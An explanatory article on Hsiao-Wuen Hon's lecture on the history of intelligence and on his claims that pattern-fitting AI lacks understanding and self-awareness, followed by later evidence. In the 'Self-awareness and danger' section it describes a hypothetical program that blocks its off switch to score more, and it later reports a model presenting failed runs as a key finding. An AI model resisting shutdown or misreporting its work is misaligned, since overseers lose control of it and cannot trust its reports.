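# Hsiao-Wuen Hon's lecture "A Brief History of Intelligence" (智能简史)

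## Who Hon is, and where the lecture was given, reprinted and discussed

The computer scientist Hsiao-Wuen Hon (洪小文) gave the Chinese-language lecture "A Brief History of Intelligence" (智能简史) around 2017, when he ran Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He traced intelligence from human evolution to the computer, and argued that the artificial intelligence (AI) of the time fitted patterns in data without understanding them and had no self-awareness.

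### Hon's career

Hon's field is speech recognition. He graduated from Carnegie Mellon University in 1992. In *洪小文博士在卡内基·梅隆大学 2019 毕业典礼上的演讲*, a speech to the university's computer science graduates, Hon (2019) thanked his adviser there, Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition. He said he had worked at Microsoft for 24 years, which puts his arrival in 1995, and in AI for more than 35.

The China Computer Federation (CCF) printed a fuller account when Hon spoke at its 2015 congress. According to CCF's *洪小文* (2015), he joined Microsoft Research Asia as deputy head in 2004 and became its head in 2007. Between 2005 and 2007 he also founded and led the centre that developed Microsoft's search engine in China, and in 2014 he also became chairman of the company's Asia-Pacific research and development group. By then he held 36 patents, had published more than a hundred papers and had co-written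 *Spoken Language Processing*, a textbook on speech technology. 科技日报's *AI时代人类智慧将更具价值* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes him as the group's former chairman.

### Machine learning and neural networks

Speech recognition was one of the first branches of AI in which machine learning replaced hand-written rules, and Hon's argument depends on what machine learning does. In the older method, a programmer writes rules for recognizing each sound, such as which features identify the vowel "a". In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a program full of adjustable numbers and a set of examples, perhaps thousands of recordings with correct transcripts. The computer then changes the numbers until the program's outputs match the examples.

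The systems that people argued over in 2017 were mostly neural networks, programs whose design borrows loosely from brain cells. Each unit in the network takes in several numbers, such as the brightness of the dots in a photograph, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant, which is also adjustable. A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and "deep learning" means machine learning with many such layers.

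Training begins with random weights, so the first guesses are worthless. For each example, the computer measures the gap between the network's guess and the right answer. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would narrow the gap, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. After many steps, the network can usually handle photographs or recordings it wasn't trained on.

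A network that recognises cats fits patterns: it has picked up regularities in the pixels that go with the label "cat", and it uses them to predict the label for a new picture. Nobody has written a definition of a cat into it. Whether a program that fits patterns well enough also understands anything is a separate question. Understanding here means grasping what something means or why it holds, and researchers disagree even on how to test for it.

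Neural networks were already decades old at their turning point, which the teaching slides of the lecturer 胡 (2025) date to October 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with 83.6% accuracy. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had built it with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and the three set up a company with no product and no business. Four firms bid for it by email that December. When the price reached $44 million and only Google and the Chinese search company Baidu remained, the sellers stopped the auction and sold to Google. Baidu had made the first offer in October, when Yu Kai, one of its managers, offered Hinton a million dollars in research money. So by the time of Hon's lecture, large Chinese companies had been pursuing deep learning for about five years.

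### What the record of the lecture holds

Web searches for the Chinese title together with Hon's name found no transcript, date, venue, audience, reprint or published reaction, so these remain unconfirmed.

The English title alone does not identify the lecture, because several unrelated works share it. GoldLab Foundation's *The Evolution of Human Intelligence* announces a talk by Max Bennett on his book *A Brief History of Intelligence*, which follows five evolutionary breakthroughs in the making of the human brain. The book came out in 2023, and its subject, evolution and AI, is close enough to Hon's that the two could be confused. Yu and Yu (2023), in *A Brief History of Intelligence*, cover history from the Big Bang to the metaverse. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, a note for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that he thought of a talk Stephen Hawking had just given near London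 as "a brief history of intelligence".

Hon's other talks from these years are much better documented. None is titled 智能简史, but they help put the lecture in context by showing which subjects he spoke about in public and what kinds of audience he had.

### The documented talks, 2015 to 2017

Hon tried out his themes at "Computing in the 21st Century", Microsoft Research Asia's annual academic conference. *Age of AI* (Hon, 2015) began with the goal computer scientists had pursued since the 1950s, a machine that can do what seems to need human intelligence, and went through the progress on chess, conversation and reading images. Its full title expands "AI" as artificial, agglomerative, adaptive and ambient intelligence. The conference invitation, *2015年“二十一世纪的计算”学术研讨会* (Microsoft, 2015), also starts in the past, with Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose 1920 play introduced the word "robot".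 The China Computer Federation announced that Hon would also give "Age of AI" at its congress that year.

Hon also lectured under the same four-part title at the mathematics department of Tsinghua University in Beijing on 21 April, at the invitation of the mathematician Cheng Shiu-Yuen (郑绍远). The university's write-up, *微软全球资深副总裁洪小文博士做客清华*, gives no year, but it mentions that Hon showed How-Old, a Microsoft website that guesses a person's age from a photograph. Microsoft launched How-Old on 30 April 2015, so the lecture took place in 2016 at the earliest.

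At Tsinghua, Hon spoke to a full room of students and teachers in a lecture series meant to give undergraduates an overview of mathematics. Much of the lecture described products. Under agglomerative and adaptive intelligence, he covered the chatbot Xiaoice (小冰), which could chat through text, pictures and voice, and Microsoft's academic search and image recognition. Under ambient intelligence, he discussed the voice assistant Cortana and video analysis, then whether AI threatens people. He ended by proposing to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", in which machines extend human abilities rather than replace people.

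By the end of 2016, Hon had moved from a product tour to a comparison between machines and people. The abstract of *Co-Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence* (Hon, 2016) begins with the tools that humans have made throughout history and presents computers and AI as the latest of them. It then contrasts computer vision and data mining, where AI had shown human-like ability, with creativity and judgment, where people excel. Of all the documented talks, this one comes closest to a history of intelligence, but it is a different talk, and its wording is not evidence of what Hon said in 智能简史.

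Hon gave "Co-Evolution" at the 2016 Microsoft conference, which Microsoft's *Computing in the 21st Century 2017* (2017) places in Seoul. He gave it again on the morning of 15 December 2017 at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where the dean of engineering, Tim Cheng, introduced him. HKUST's *Microsoft’s talk on “Co-Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence”* (2017) reports a full house that included many computer science professors who had known Hon for years. Yale Center Beijing advertised an event with the 2016 abstract nearly word for word. Brain Networks Laboratory (Choe Lab), an academic research group, reposted the abstract on its blog in July 2018 in *Co-evolution and AI* (2018). The repost is a small sign of interest among researchers, but only in "Co-Evolution".

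The Microsoft conference met in Harbin, in north-eastern China, on 19 October 2017, between the Seoul and Hong Kong events. Microsoft's programme lists Hon's keynote in the last slot of the afternoon, under the title "Helping Machines and People Learn". The keynote was therefore not 智能简史, although the conference was the most prominent occasion in the year usually given for that lecture.

The invitation to Harbin has the broad scope that the title 智能简史 suggests. In Microsoft's *2017年“二十一世纪的计算”学术研讨会* (2024), the conference chair, Chin-Yew Lin of Microsoft Research Asia, starts with fire and the wheel, continues through printing to space flight, and presents AI as the largest accelerator of human progress so far. Lin also addresses readers as the first generation of humans to live alongside AI. Although the words are Lin's, they show that it came naturally at Hon's laboratory that autumn to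 describe AI as the latest chapter of human history.

In *Asia Vision Series*, Koh also interviewed Hon for Microsoft's Asian news site about his career, Xiaoice and the relation between artificial and human intelligence.

### The argument in China over AI

The game of Go had made AI a subject of general conversation in China. Go, which the Chinese call *weiqi*, has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks to propose moves and judge positions. It beat the professional player Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one, which 胡 lists among the landmarks of the field. ZOMI records in *2017 AI 大事件*, a set of teaching slides on the year's events, that AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three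 games to nil in May 2017.

AlphaGo's victories could support opposite conclusions. A worried listener could conclude that a machine had surpassed the best human players at something long regarded as a test of intuition. But the program could only play Go, a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and a sceptic could add that it could not even hold a conversation about the game. Both descriptions are accurate, so the results could not settle whether such a program understands anything, and people argued the question on other grounds.

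Hawking took the worried side in a video address to the GMIC technology conference in Beijing at the end of April 2017. In *霍金最新演讲*, 霍金 (2017) said that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. He also answered eight questions from Chinese technology executives, scientists, investors and internet users. A Chinese science site had posted the video and text by 5 May, about three weeks before Ke Jie's match.

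In July the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose books *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus* sold widely in China, gave a talk in Beijing. The Shanghai daily 文汇报 (2017) (Wenhui Bao) printed a discussion of it on 19 July. Liu Dingyi, an engineer, asked about Harari's forecast that "inorganic" humans would gradually replace organic ones and move to Mars within the lifetime of people now alive. Yu Hai, a panellist, agreed with Harari on one point, that every intelligent machine so far had intelligence but no consciousness. Yu said the forecast fails for that reason, because it assumes that the inorganic beings are conscious. Yu thought a machine might learn what people like without understanding why they are glad or angry, or why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

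Yu's answer has a gap, because a machine could displace people or do them great harm without self-awareness. It would need only the ability and a goal that conflicts with theirs. Self-awareness here means being conscious of oneself as a subject with experiences, which is much more than skill. Much of the Chinese discussion in 2017 went from saying that machines have no self-awareness to saying that they are no threat, which is a different claim.

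Hon took part in one such discussion on 25 March 2017, an evening roundtable about life in 2045 at the Boao Forum for Asia, a yearly meeting of political and business leaders on the island of Hainan. The eighteen other guests included the science-fiction writer Hao Jingfang, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search company Sogou. The forum's summary, *2045 请回答* (博鳌亚洲论坛, 2017), lists among the main points that AI is unlikely to acquire self-awareness or emotions and will not become a true living thing, and that it cannot replace human feeling and imagination in art. The forum credits these points to the roundtable as a whole, so they cannot count as Hon's words. They do show that the view that machines lack self-awareness was mainstream at that gathering, months before the Harari discussion.

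Several of the same people had met that afternoon on a panel of scientists. According to 博鳌亚洲论坛's *人工智能* (2017), that panel, too, held that AI replaced human beings only in science-fiction films. The neuroscientist Lu Bai of Tsinghua argued that AI would need brain science to advance. Goertzel expected the next stage to come from a mixture of physics, biology and data.

Specialists were debating a narrower question about method. At a conference in Beijing on 21 and 22 May, the computer scientist Shan Shiguang, who had also been at the Boao roundtable, asked a panel whether deep learning on ever more data was the final answer to general AI, meaning a system able to handle any kind of intellectual task, or whether the field needed another approach. In 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), a transcript of the session, Shan recalls that AI had already been through two booms and two collapses. The panel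 included speakers from both industry and universities, among them Yan Shuicheng of the internet security company 360 and Huang Tiejun of Peking University. Shan's question is more relevant to a claim about pattern fitting than Hawking's warning is, because it concerns what the method can achieve rather than consciousness.

Investment added to the excitement about AI. AI companies raised more than $1.5 billion in equity funding in the first half of 2016, according to Asian Scientist's *The AI Spring Is Coming* (2017), an article in which Hon comes across as excited and somewhat surprised by the boom. Investors wanted the subject explained to them. One result was *The Essence of AI and its Opportunities* (Zhang, 2017), a talk for an investment firm by Hongjiang Zhang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. He started with AlphaGo, went on to the basics of deep learning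 and finished with where to invest. Some people in the field were irritated that publicity, including sensational headlines shared on the messaging service WeChat, had run so far ahead of the science.

A more cautious headline about Hon, from 6 September 2017, translates roughly as "Microsoft's Hsiao-Wuen Hon: AI is still a primary-school pupil, investors should be careful!" It appears in a list of links beneath a repost of Hon's 2019 graduation speech.

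## What the lecture argues, step by step

No transcript of 智能简史 has been found, so this summary draws on Hon's other talks and interviews from 2016 onward, which covered the same subjects and together form one argument. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and the computer is the newest of these. AI works by fitting patterns in data, so it lacks the creativity, understanding and self-awareness that people have. People should therefore treat it as a partner under their control and need not fear it. Hon may have ordered or worded these steps differently in the lecture itself.

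### Tools and evolution

Hon's abstract for "Co-Evolution" groups AI with earlier tools. He explained the idea in everyday terms to Asian Scientist in January 2017, saying that people invented cars because they cannot run fast and planes because they cannot fly. He called both "expert systems", a term computer scientists use for programs that apply a store of specialist knowledge, for example to diagnose a disease. Hon's looser sense covers both AlphaGo and aeroplanes, because each outdoes people at one thing. Koh reports that Hon concluded people should regard clever machines as they already regard tractors, cars and planes.

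The comparison with a car leaves out that AI takes over some of the deciding, whereas a driver still decides where the car goes. Hon told Koh that the highest value of AI is to help people and organisations make better decisions, but a system that advises on decisions can easily end up making them.

Hon discussed evolution in a 2018 interview on the Microsoft Research Podcast. He said that DNA drives people to survive, fight for resources and love their children. Machines have no genes and so, in his view, no such drives. His case that machines are harmless depends heavily on this point.

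### What counts as intelligence

Hon told Asian Scientist that at elementary school he adored people who could do quick sums in their heads, because everyone thought they were very intelligent. Nobody thinks so now that computers do the sums. A good memory no longer counts as a sign of intelligence either, and Hon admitted on the Microsoft Research Podcast that three years after moving house he still didn't know his home phone number. At the Boao Forum in April 2018, he concluded more generally that the definition of intelligence keeps changing and that the standard should be the ability to innovate, according to the forum's brief on that session, *让人工智能“落地”* (2018).

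This is fair as history, but it makes the argument hard to refute. If a skill stops counting as intelligence once a machine masters it, no machine can ever qualify as intelligent. Innovation could serve as a test only if someone said beforehand what a machine would have to produce, and Hon did not do so in his remarks at Boao.

### How machine learning fits patterns

The first AI researchers wanted to simulate human intelligence. In Microsoft's *The art of augmentation*, an article from 2019 or later, Hon says the research soon took another direction, which led to models that discover knowledge in large amounts of data. Tie-Yan Liu (刘铁岩), his deputy at the Beijing laboratory, gave a more technical explanation in his December 2017 slides, *机器学习的大数据思辨*. He wrote that deep learning uses complex models to fit data extremely well, and that large models need many training samples.

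The training described earlier, in which a computer nudges weights until the guesses improve, follows a single rule:

choose θ to minimise (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers. There are n examples, each with an input x_i and a right answer y_i. The program's guess for that input is f_θ(x_i), and L measures how far the guess is from the answer. The rule, which has no term for meaning or causes, is to add up the errors over all the examples, divide by n, and pick the θ that makes this average smallest.

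A small invented example shows what follows from that. Suppose a seedling measures 2 cm after one week, 4 cm after two and 6 cm after three, which gives the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The program may use only lines of the form y = wx, so θ is the single number w. If L is the squared difference between guess and answer, the average error works out as

(1/3)[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 6)²] = (14/3)(w − 2)²

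At w = 1 the average error is about 4.67. Small steps that reduce the error move w from 1 to about 1.47, then to 1.72, and on towards 2, where the error is zero, a perfect result by the training rule. The fitted line predicts a height of 20 cm for week ten. But if this kind of plant stops growing at 10 cm, the prediction is twice the real height, and no one could have detected the mistake from the three measurements.

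Engineers face the same problem with self-driving cars. According to 博鳌亚洲论坛, Shan Shiguang said at the 2017 Boao roundtable that a machine could learn hundreds or thousands of driving behaviours as long as someone could sample the experience, but that accidents and malfunctions were difficult because examples of them are hard to collect. Ben Goertzel thought that within thirty years AI would probably learn from small samples and even foresee problems that had never occurred.

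The seedling example only partly supports Hon's argument. A more flexible curve, fitted to measurements that include weeks eight and nine, would pick up the levelling off. A gardener would predict it from the start, but only from having watched other plants. A person who saw the three pairs of numbers without knowing they described a plant would probably also say 20.

### New ideas without data

Hon's boldest claim is that people can still form new ideas and judgments when they have no data, and AI cannot. In his lecture at Tsinghua, as the university (清华大学) reports it, he said that human intellect lies in judgment and creativity, though he also credited AI and big data with a huge contribution to speeding up research. He ranked wisdom above intellect, but later said on the Microsoft Research Podcast that he did not feel qualified to define it.

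His favourite example was Einstein, who Hon said had no big data and "probably has zero data". Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, about a century before instruments first detected them in 2015. But he had data to work from when he developed the theory behind that prediction. Physicists already knew that heavy and light bodies fall equally fast, and that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein checked his equations against the Mercury figure in 1915. Hon put the point better elsewhere in the same interview, when he said human intelligence mostly works with "small data".

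Liu also framed the question in terms of small data, and his slides weaken the contrast between people and machines. He noted that people often learn from very few samples but are helpless at unfamiliar tasks that do not occur in nature, such as sorting strings of zeros and ones into classes. He gave two hypotheses for why they do so well elsewhere. They may have learned how to represent a new task from earlier, related ones (transfer), or they may inherit efficient mental structures through their genes. On either hypothesis, someone who seems to judge without data is drawing on data from earlier in life or from the species' past. People and machines would then differ in how much data they need and where it comes from, and engineers could hope to narrow that difference. Liu asked how to make deep learning less dependent on big data.

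In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Liu argued that this was possible because Go is special. Its rules determine when a game ends and who has won, so a computer can generate as many scored games as needed, which most tasks in life don't allow.

At Boao in 2018 Hon gave a different reason for denying that computers innovate, namely that people write all their programs. Ada Lovelace made much the same objection in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines frequently surprised him. Machine learning strengthens Turing's reply, because programmers write the training procedure but the procedure sets the weights. AlphaGo's programmers could not have beaten Lee Sedol themselves. Hon did tell Microsoft that someone might one day work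 out how AI could write its own algorithms, though he didn't see that happening at the time.

### Does training on data rule out understanding?

On the Microsoft Research Podcast, Hon called most of AI a black box and said, "You can solve the what problem, but cannot solve the why problem." The remark combines two complaints, that engineers cannot explain why a network gave a particular answer and that the network does not grasp why the answer is right. The first does not establish the second. Discussing creativity a little later, Hon said that people have ideas but cannot explain where the ideas came from. If that doesn't count against human understanding, a network's opacity cannot settle whether the network understands.

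The word "understanding" has more than one meaning. In his abstract for "Age of AI", Hon promised milestone results in "natural language understanding", the standard name in computer science for getting programs to handle language usefully. Machines already understood a good deal in that sense in 2015, so anyone who denies that they understand must mean something more by the word.

The American philosopher John Searle tried to say what that something more is in a 1980 article, "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rule book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of the conversation.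 Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise only manipulates symbols by their shape, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

According to the systems reply, which Searle discussed in the same article, the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and boxes. The man is only one component, like a single part of a brain. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what a single character meant. Defenders of the reply argue that a man who ran the rules from memory might be supporting a second process that does understand Chinese, and that his own ignorance would be no evidence about that process. The two sides have no agreed test that could decide the question.

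Hon's laboratory had built something close to Searle's room, a chatbot called Xiaoice that learned to converse from real exchanges on Chinese social networks. Hon told Asian Scientist that by January 2017 Xiaoice and its Japanese version had more than 40 million users, and that a typical session ran to over twenty exchanges. According to Koh, a quarter of the young Chinese who chatted with it had reportedly told it "I love you". Hon pointed out that users knew they were talking to a program, so their affection shows only that people can have a good conversation without settling what the other party understands.

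Wang Xiaochuan of Sogou proposed a stricter test at the 2017 Boao roundtable. According to 博鳌亚洲论坛, Wang said that a machine that could express thought in writing would have achieved strong AI, because such writing requires understanding the world and life. He doubted that a machine could do this within thirty years. Searle would reject the test, since the man in his Chinese room could pass it with a good enough rule book.

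Searle's argument supports Hon less than it seems to. If it is sound, it applies to every program, including one whose rules a person wrote by hand, so it doesn't depend on training on data. If the systems reply is right, a trained program might understand after all. To get from "trained on data" to "does not understand", Hon must also assume that nothing can come to understand by fitting examples. That assumption is hard to defend, because children learn to speak from the talk around them. Pattern fitting does justify suspicion of good results on familiar cases, since the line also fit the seedling's first three weeks perfectly.

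### Human plus machine

Hon drew a division of labour from the contrast between people and machines. He told Koh that computers are "the best-ever left brain", meaning logic and rationality, while people are the right brain, with creativity, judgment and wisdom. The two halves of a real brain do not divide the work so neatly. He offered the equation AI + HI = intelligence, where HI is human intelligence. In his Tsinghua lecture he called this combination "augmented intelligence" and ended with another version of the equation, "Human+Machine=Superman".

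In practice, the person supplies the question or the hypothesis and the machine goes through the data. "Just imagine if Einstein had had AI to help test out his theories," Hon told Microsoft. The same article describes the shipping line OOCL, which manages its fleet and containers with an AI model, and a system that Pfizer and a Beijing hospital are developing to help specialists diagnose fungal infections. Hon argued that once machines take on routine work, people have more time for work that needs imagination.

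The plus sign implies that adding a person always improves the result, but that depends on who overrules whom. Suppose a diagnostic program is right about 90 patients in 100, and a doctor who reviews its answers corrects three wrong ones but changes seven right ones to wrong. The pair now gets 86 right, fewer than the program alone. A doctor who changed only wrong answers would raise the score. So the slogan holds where people can tell when the machine has failed. Hon's "Co-Evolution" abstract calls for something close to this skill, a sound understanding of what the technology can and cannot do.

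Hon also thought it was clear that people should be in charge of machines. He said on the Microsoft Research Podcast that people are the masters because they invented the machines, and he saw no moral issue in saying so because, in his view, machines are not a real form of life. The claim about inner life matters a great deal here because, if a machine did have experiences, its treatment would become a moral question however obedient it was.

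### Self-awareness and danger

Hon had once worried about machines after watching *Terminator 2*, but he later told Koh there was no proof that anyone can program consciousness into one. A machine by itself is "like a dead horse", he said, and can do nothing until someone programs it. He told Microsoft there was also a reason not to try, because "if something has consciousness, you cannot control it", and he thought nobody would see a point in building a machine that disobeys. Yu Hai similarly trusted, in 文汇报 in July 2017, that future humans would not let their own creation destroy them. That trust has to cover every laboratory and government able to build such a machine.

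Consciousness involves subjective experience, such as the sourness of a lemon, an example from *人工意识* (2025) by the Peking University professor Lin Zuoquan (林作铨). Pursuing a goal requires much less, because a program only has to choose its actions by how well they score on some measure.

Suppose a program directing delivery robots earns one point for each parcel and delivers ten an hour. Its operator plans to switch it off after three hours, which would leave it with 30 points. If it could block the switch and run for ten hours, it would earn 100. A program that always takes the highest-scoring action will block the switch, although it feels no fear and has no genes to pass on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek both. This undercuts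 Hon's point about DNA, because a badly chosen score could produce a drive to survive, as evolution does.

The illustration assumes a program that can foresee being switched off and has some way to prevent it. AlphaGo could plan ahead only on a Go board, so it was safe and would have been even if it had been conscious.

Consciousness also doesn't make a thing uncontrollable. Riders can control horses, which are conscious, and a train can run out of control without having a mind. Some of Hon's fellow guests at the 2017 Boao roundtable saw dangers in AI that don't depend on consciousness. 博鳌亚洲论坛 reports that Hu Song, a technology executive, was frightened by the sweeping powers AI would have if it controlled self-driving cars through the cloud, and wanted such systems isolated from physical controls. The novelist Hao Jingfang warned that a highly intelligent, networked AI could control people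 through all their devices. Wang, by contrast, tied the threat to living machines, and thought that they were technically impossible and that people would choose not to build them. Hon later argued along the same lines as Wang.

### The risks Hon accepts

Hon thought people could do harm with AI. He said on the Microsoft Research Podcast that there is a human designer behind any machine that does harm, so "we better regulate the human". The host, Gretchen Huizinga, raised the harder case of a system that one person designs for a good purpose and another uses for a bad one. Hon replied that people were still responsible. He interpreted Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics the same way, telling Koh that all laws apply to humans, not machines.

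This is a sensible view of responsibility, and it does not let a company blame its software. But it is an incomplete account of what can go wrong, because a person can be responsible for harm that nobody intended. The designer of the delivery program wanted parcels delivered but chose its score carelessly. Testing might have caught that error, but rules against bad motives would not have.

In remarks from 2019 or later, Hon called for ethical safeguards and regulation, and he wanted scientists and policymakers to ask what computers should do as well as what they can do. Microsoft lists six principles alongside his remarks: fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. Hon's comments about bad designers don't address accidents, but the reliability and safety principle covers them, since an AI system can fail that standard even when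 everyone involved means well.

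## What later AI systems show about Hon's claims

When Hon gave these talks, the best-known AI systems played Go, recognised photographs and held conversations. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading systems have been large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Their basic training follows the rule given earlier, with the text so far as the input x and the next piece as the right answer y. "Pattern fitting" therefore still fairly describes how engineers build AI.

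Developers now add a training stage that resembles AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Proof-checking software gives mathematics the automatic scoring that Tie-Yan Liu had thought was special to Go. Some of the strongest evidence against Hon's claims comes from mathematics.

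### New ideas

On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. Suppose roads could join four towns at these prices: A–B costs 1, B–C costs 2, A–C costs 3, C–D costs 4 and B–D costs 5. The cheapest set that connects all four towns is A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total of 7. A simple method goes through the roads from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. But sorting a long list of prices is slow, because doubling the number of roads more than doubles the work. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time algorithm, whose work grows in proportion to the size of the network.

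Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they already had one that relied on random choices. The best algorithm without random choices took time proportional to n α(n), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. The improvement therefore matters more in theory than in practice. Still, the problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. Khanna and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the work themselves, then simplified it.

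Hon's innovation test at Boao did not specify what a machine would have to produce, whereas here computer scientists had specified the target long before any machine reached it. Hon proposed that a person supplies the hypothesis and the machine helps to test it, but in this case GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the ideas and people tested them.

The model had trained on a vast amount of text, presumably including decades of research on spanning trees, so this is not evidence about ideas formed without data. The people who had tried and failed also knew that research. Hon's claim holds only if it is about forming ideas from no data at all, which Einstein could not have done either.

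Other researchers that month described a more even partnership with AI. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that the ideas behind two theorems were developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning tree algorithm, credits OpenAI's models with help on some of the proofs and on the writing.

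A published breakthrough shows a model at its best and leaves out the failed attempts. The research group Epoch AI looked at more ordinary performance by giving six models, GPT-6.2 Astra among them, tasks from its own work and comparing the results with the standard it expects of employees. None of the six met that standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

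In an earlier round in October, the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. The percentages come from checklists of what a good piece of work should contain, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% does not mean a model can do 65% of the job, because the missing items may be the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. The models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first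 try.

The model that found the spanning tree algorithm fell short of an employee's standard at Epoch, probably because the tasks differed. The spanning tree problem was stated exactly, and experts could tell whether a solution was correct, but nobody can check in the same way whether a research question is worth asking. Khanna and colleagues also ran the model at its highest effort settings. Epoch's results are good evidence that AI cannot yet replace Epoch's researchers, but weak evidence that AI lacks new ideas, since tasks such as data analysis and graphic design mostly test other skills.

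*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention. Epoch asked models to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

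That is a poor result, but the comparison is hard because Epoch chose a paper whose human authors had succeeded, and nobody knows how many other researchers looked for a similar improvement and found nothing. The sample is also small, since the test covered only one technique. The test shows that AI invention is unreliable in a field where each idea needs a costly experiment, which fits the contrast with mathematics.

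### Understanding

Hon said that AI could solve the "what" problem but not the "why" problem. Correct answers alone cannot show whether he was right, so some researchers look at what happens inside the network. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a language model trained only on text, and recorded the numbers its units produced. They used some of the places to fit a simple formula that converted those numbers into latitude and longitude. When they applied the formula to places they had not used for fitting, it put most of them roughly where they belong on the map.

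Lecture slides on generative AI from National Taiwan University present this research under the heading "What are these AIs 'thinking' about?" They add a student's results for the neighbourhoods of Taiwan, from Llama and from TAIDE, a model trained on more text in traditional Chinese characters. The quotation marks around "thinking" are sensible, since the formula shows that a network contains information about location, but the network might never use it to answer anything.

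In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model uses such information. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or identified the state first. The researchers built a stand-in for the network, with parts that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which parts contributed to the answer. They found a group of parts for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

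The replacement makes the experiment convincing, because changing the Texas step would have made no difference if the model had not been using it. The researchers also found that the model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time, so it combined step-by-step reasoning with something closer to memory. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

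Nobody programmed the Texas step. The training rule only reduces errors, and an intermediate step like this evidently helps. Saying that a model "only fits patterns" therefore doesn't explain what mechanisms it has learned. The model had some understanding of American geography if understanding means combining facts to reach an answer. But if understanding means whatever the man in Searle's Chinese room lacks, the experiment can't show whether the model has it, because altering a page of the man's rule book could change his answers too.

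Newer models can still miss the reason for a result. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have asked why so many answers were missing. This is close to the weakness Hon described, although people make the same mistake, and one case cannot show how often a model makes it.

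In mathematics, the difference between solving a problem and understanding the solution has become a public issue. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Tao. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. But they object that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a means to conceptual understanding and a rough measure of it.

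*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), gives the reasoning at more length. A famous problem serves as a landmark because whoever solves it has usually found a new method or concept. Mathematicians then discuss and simplify the solution, sometimes for decades, until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They think that even a correct and new idea from an AI stays inert unless mathematicians develop it and connect it with the rest of the subject.

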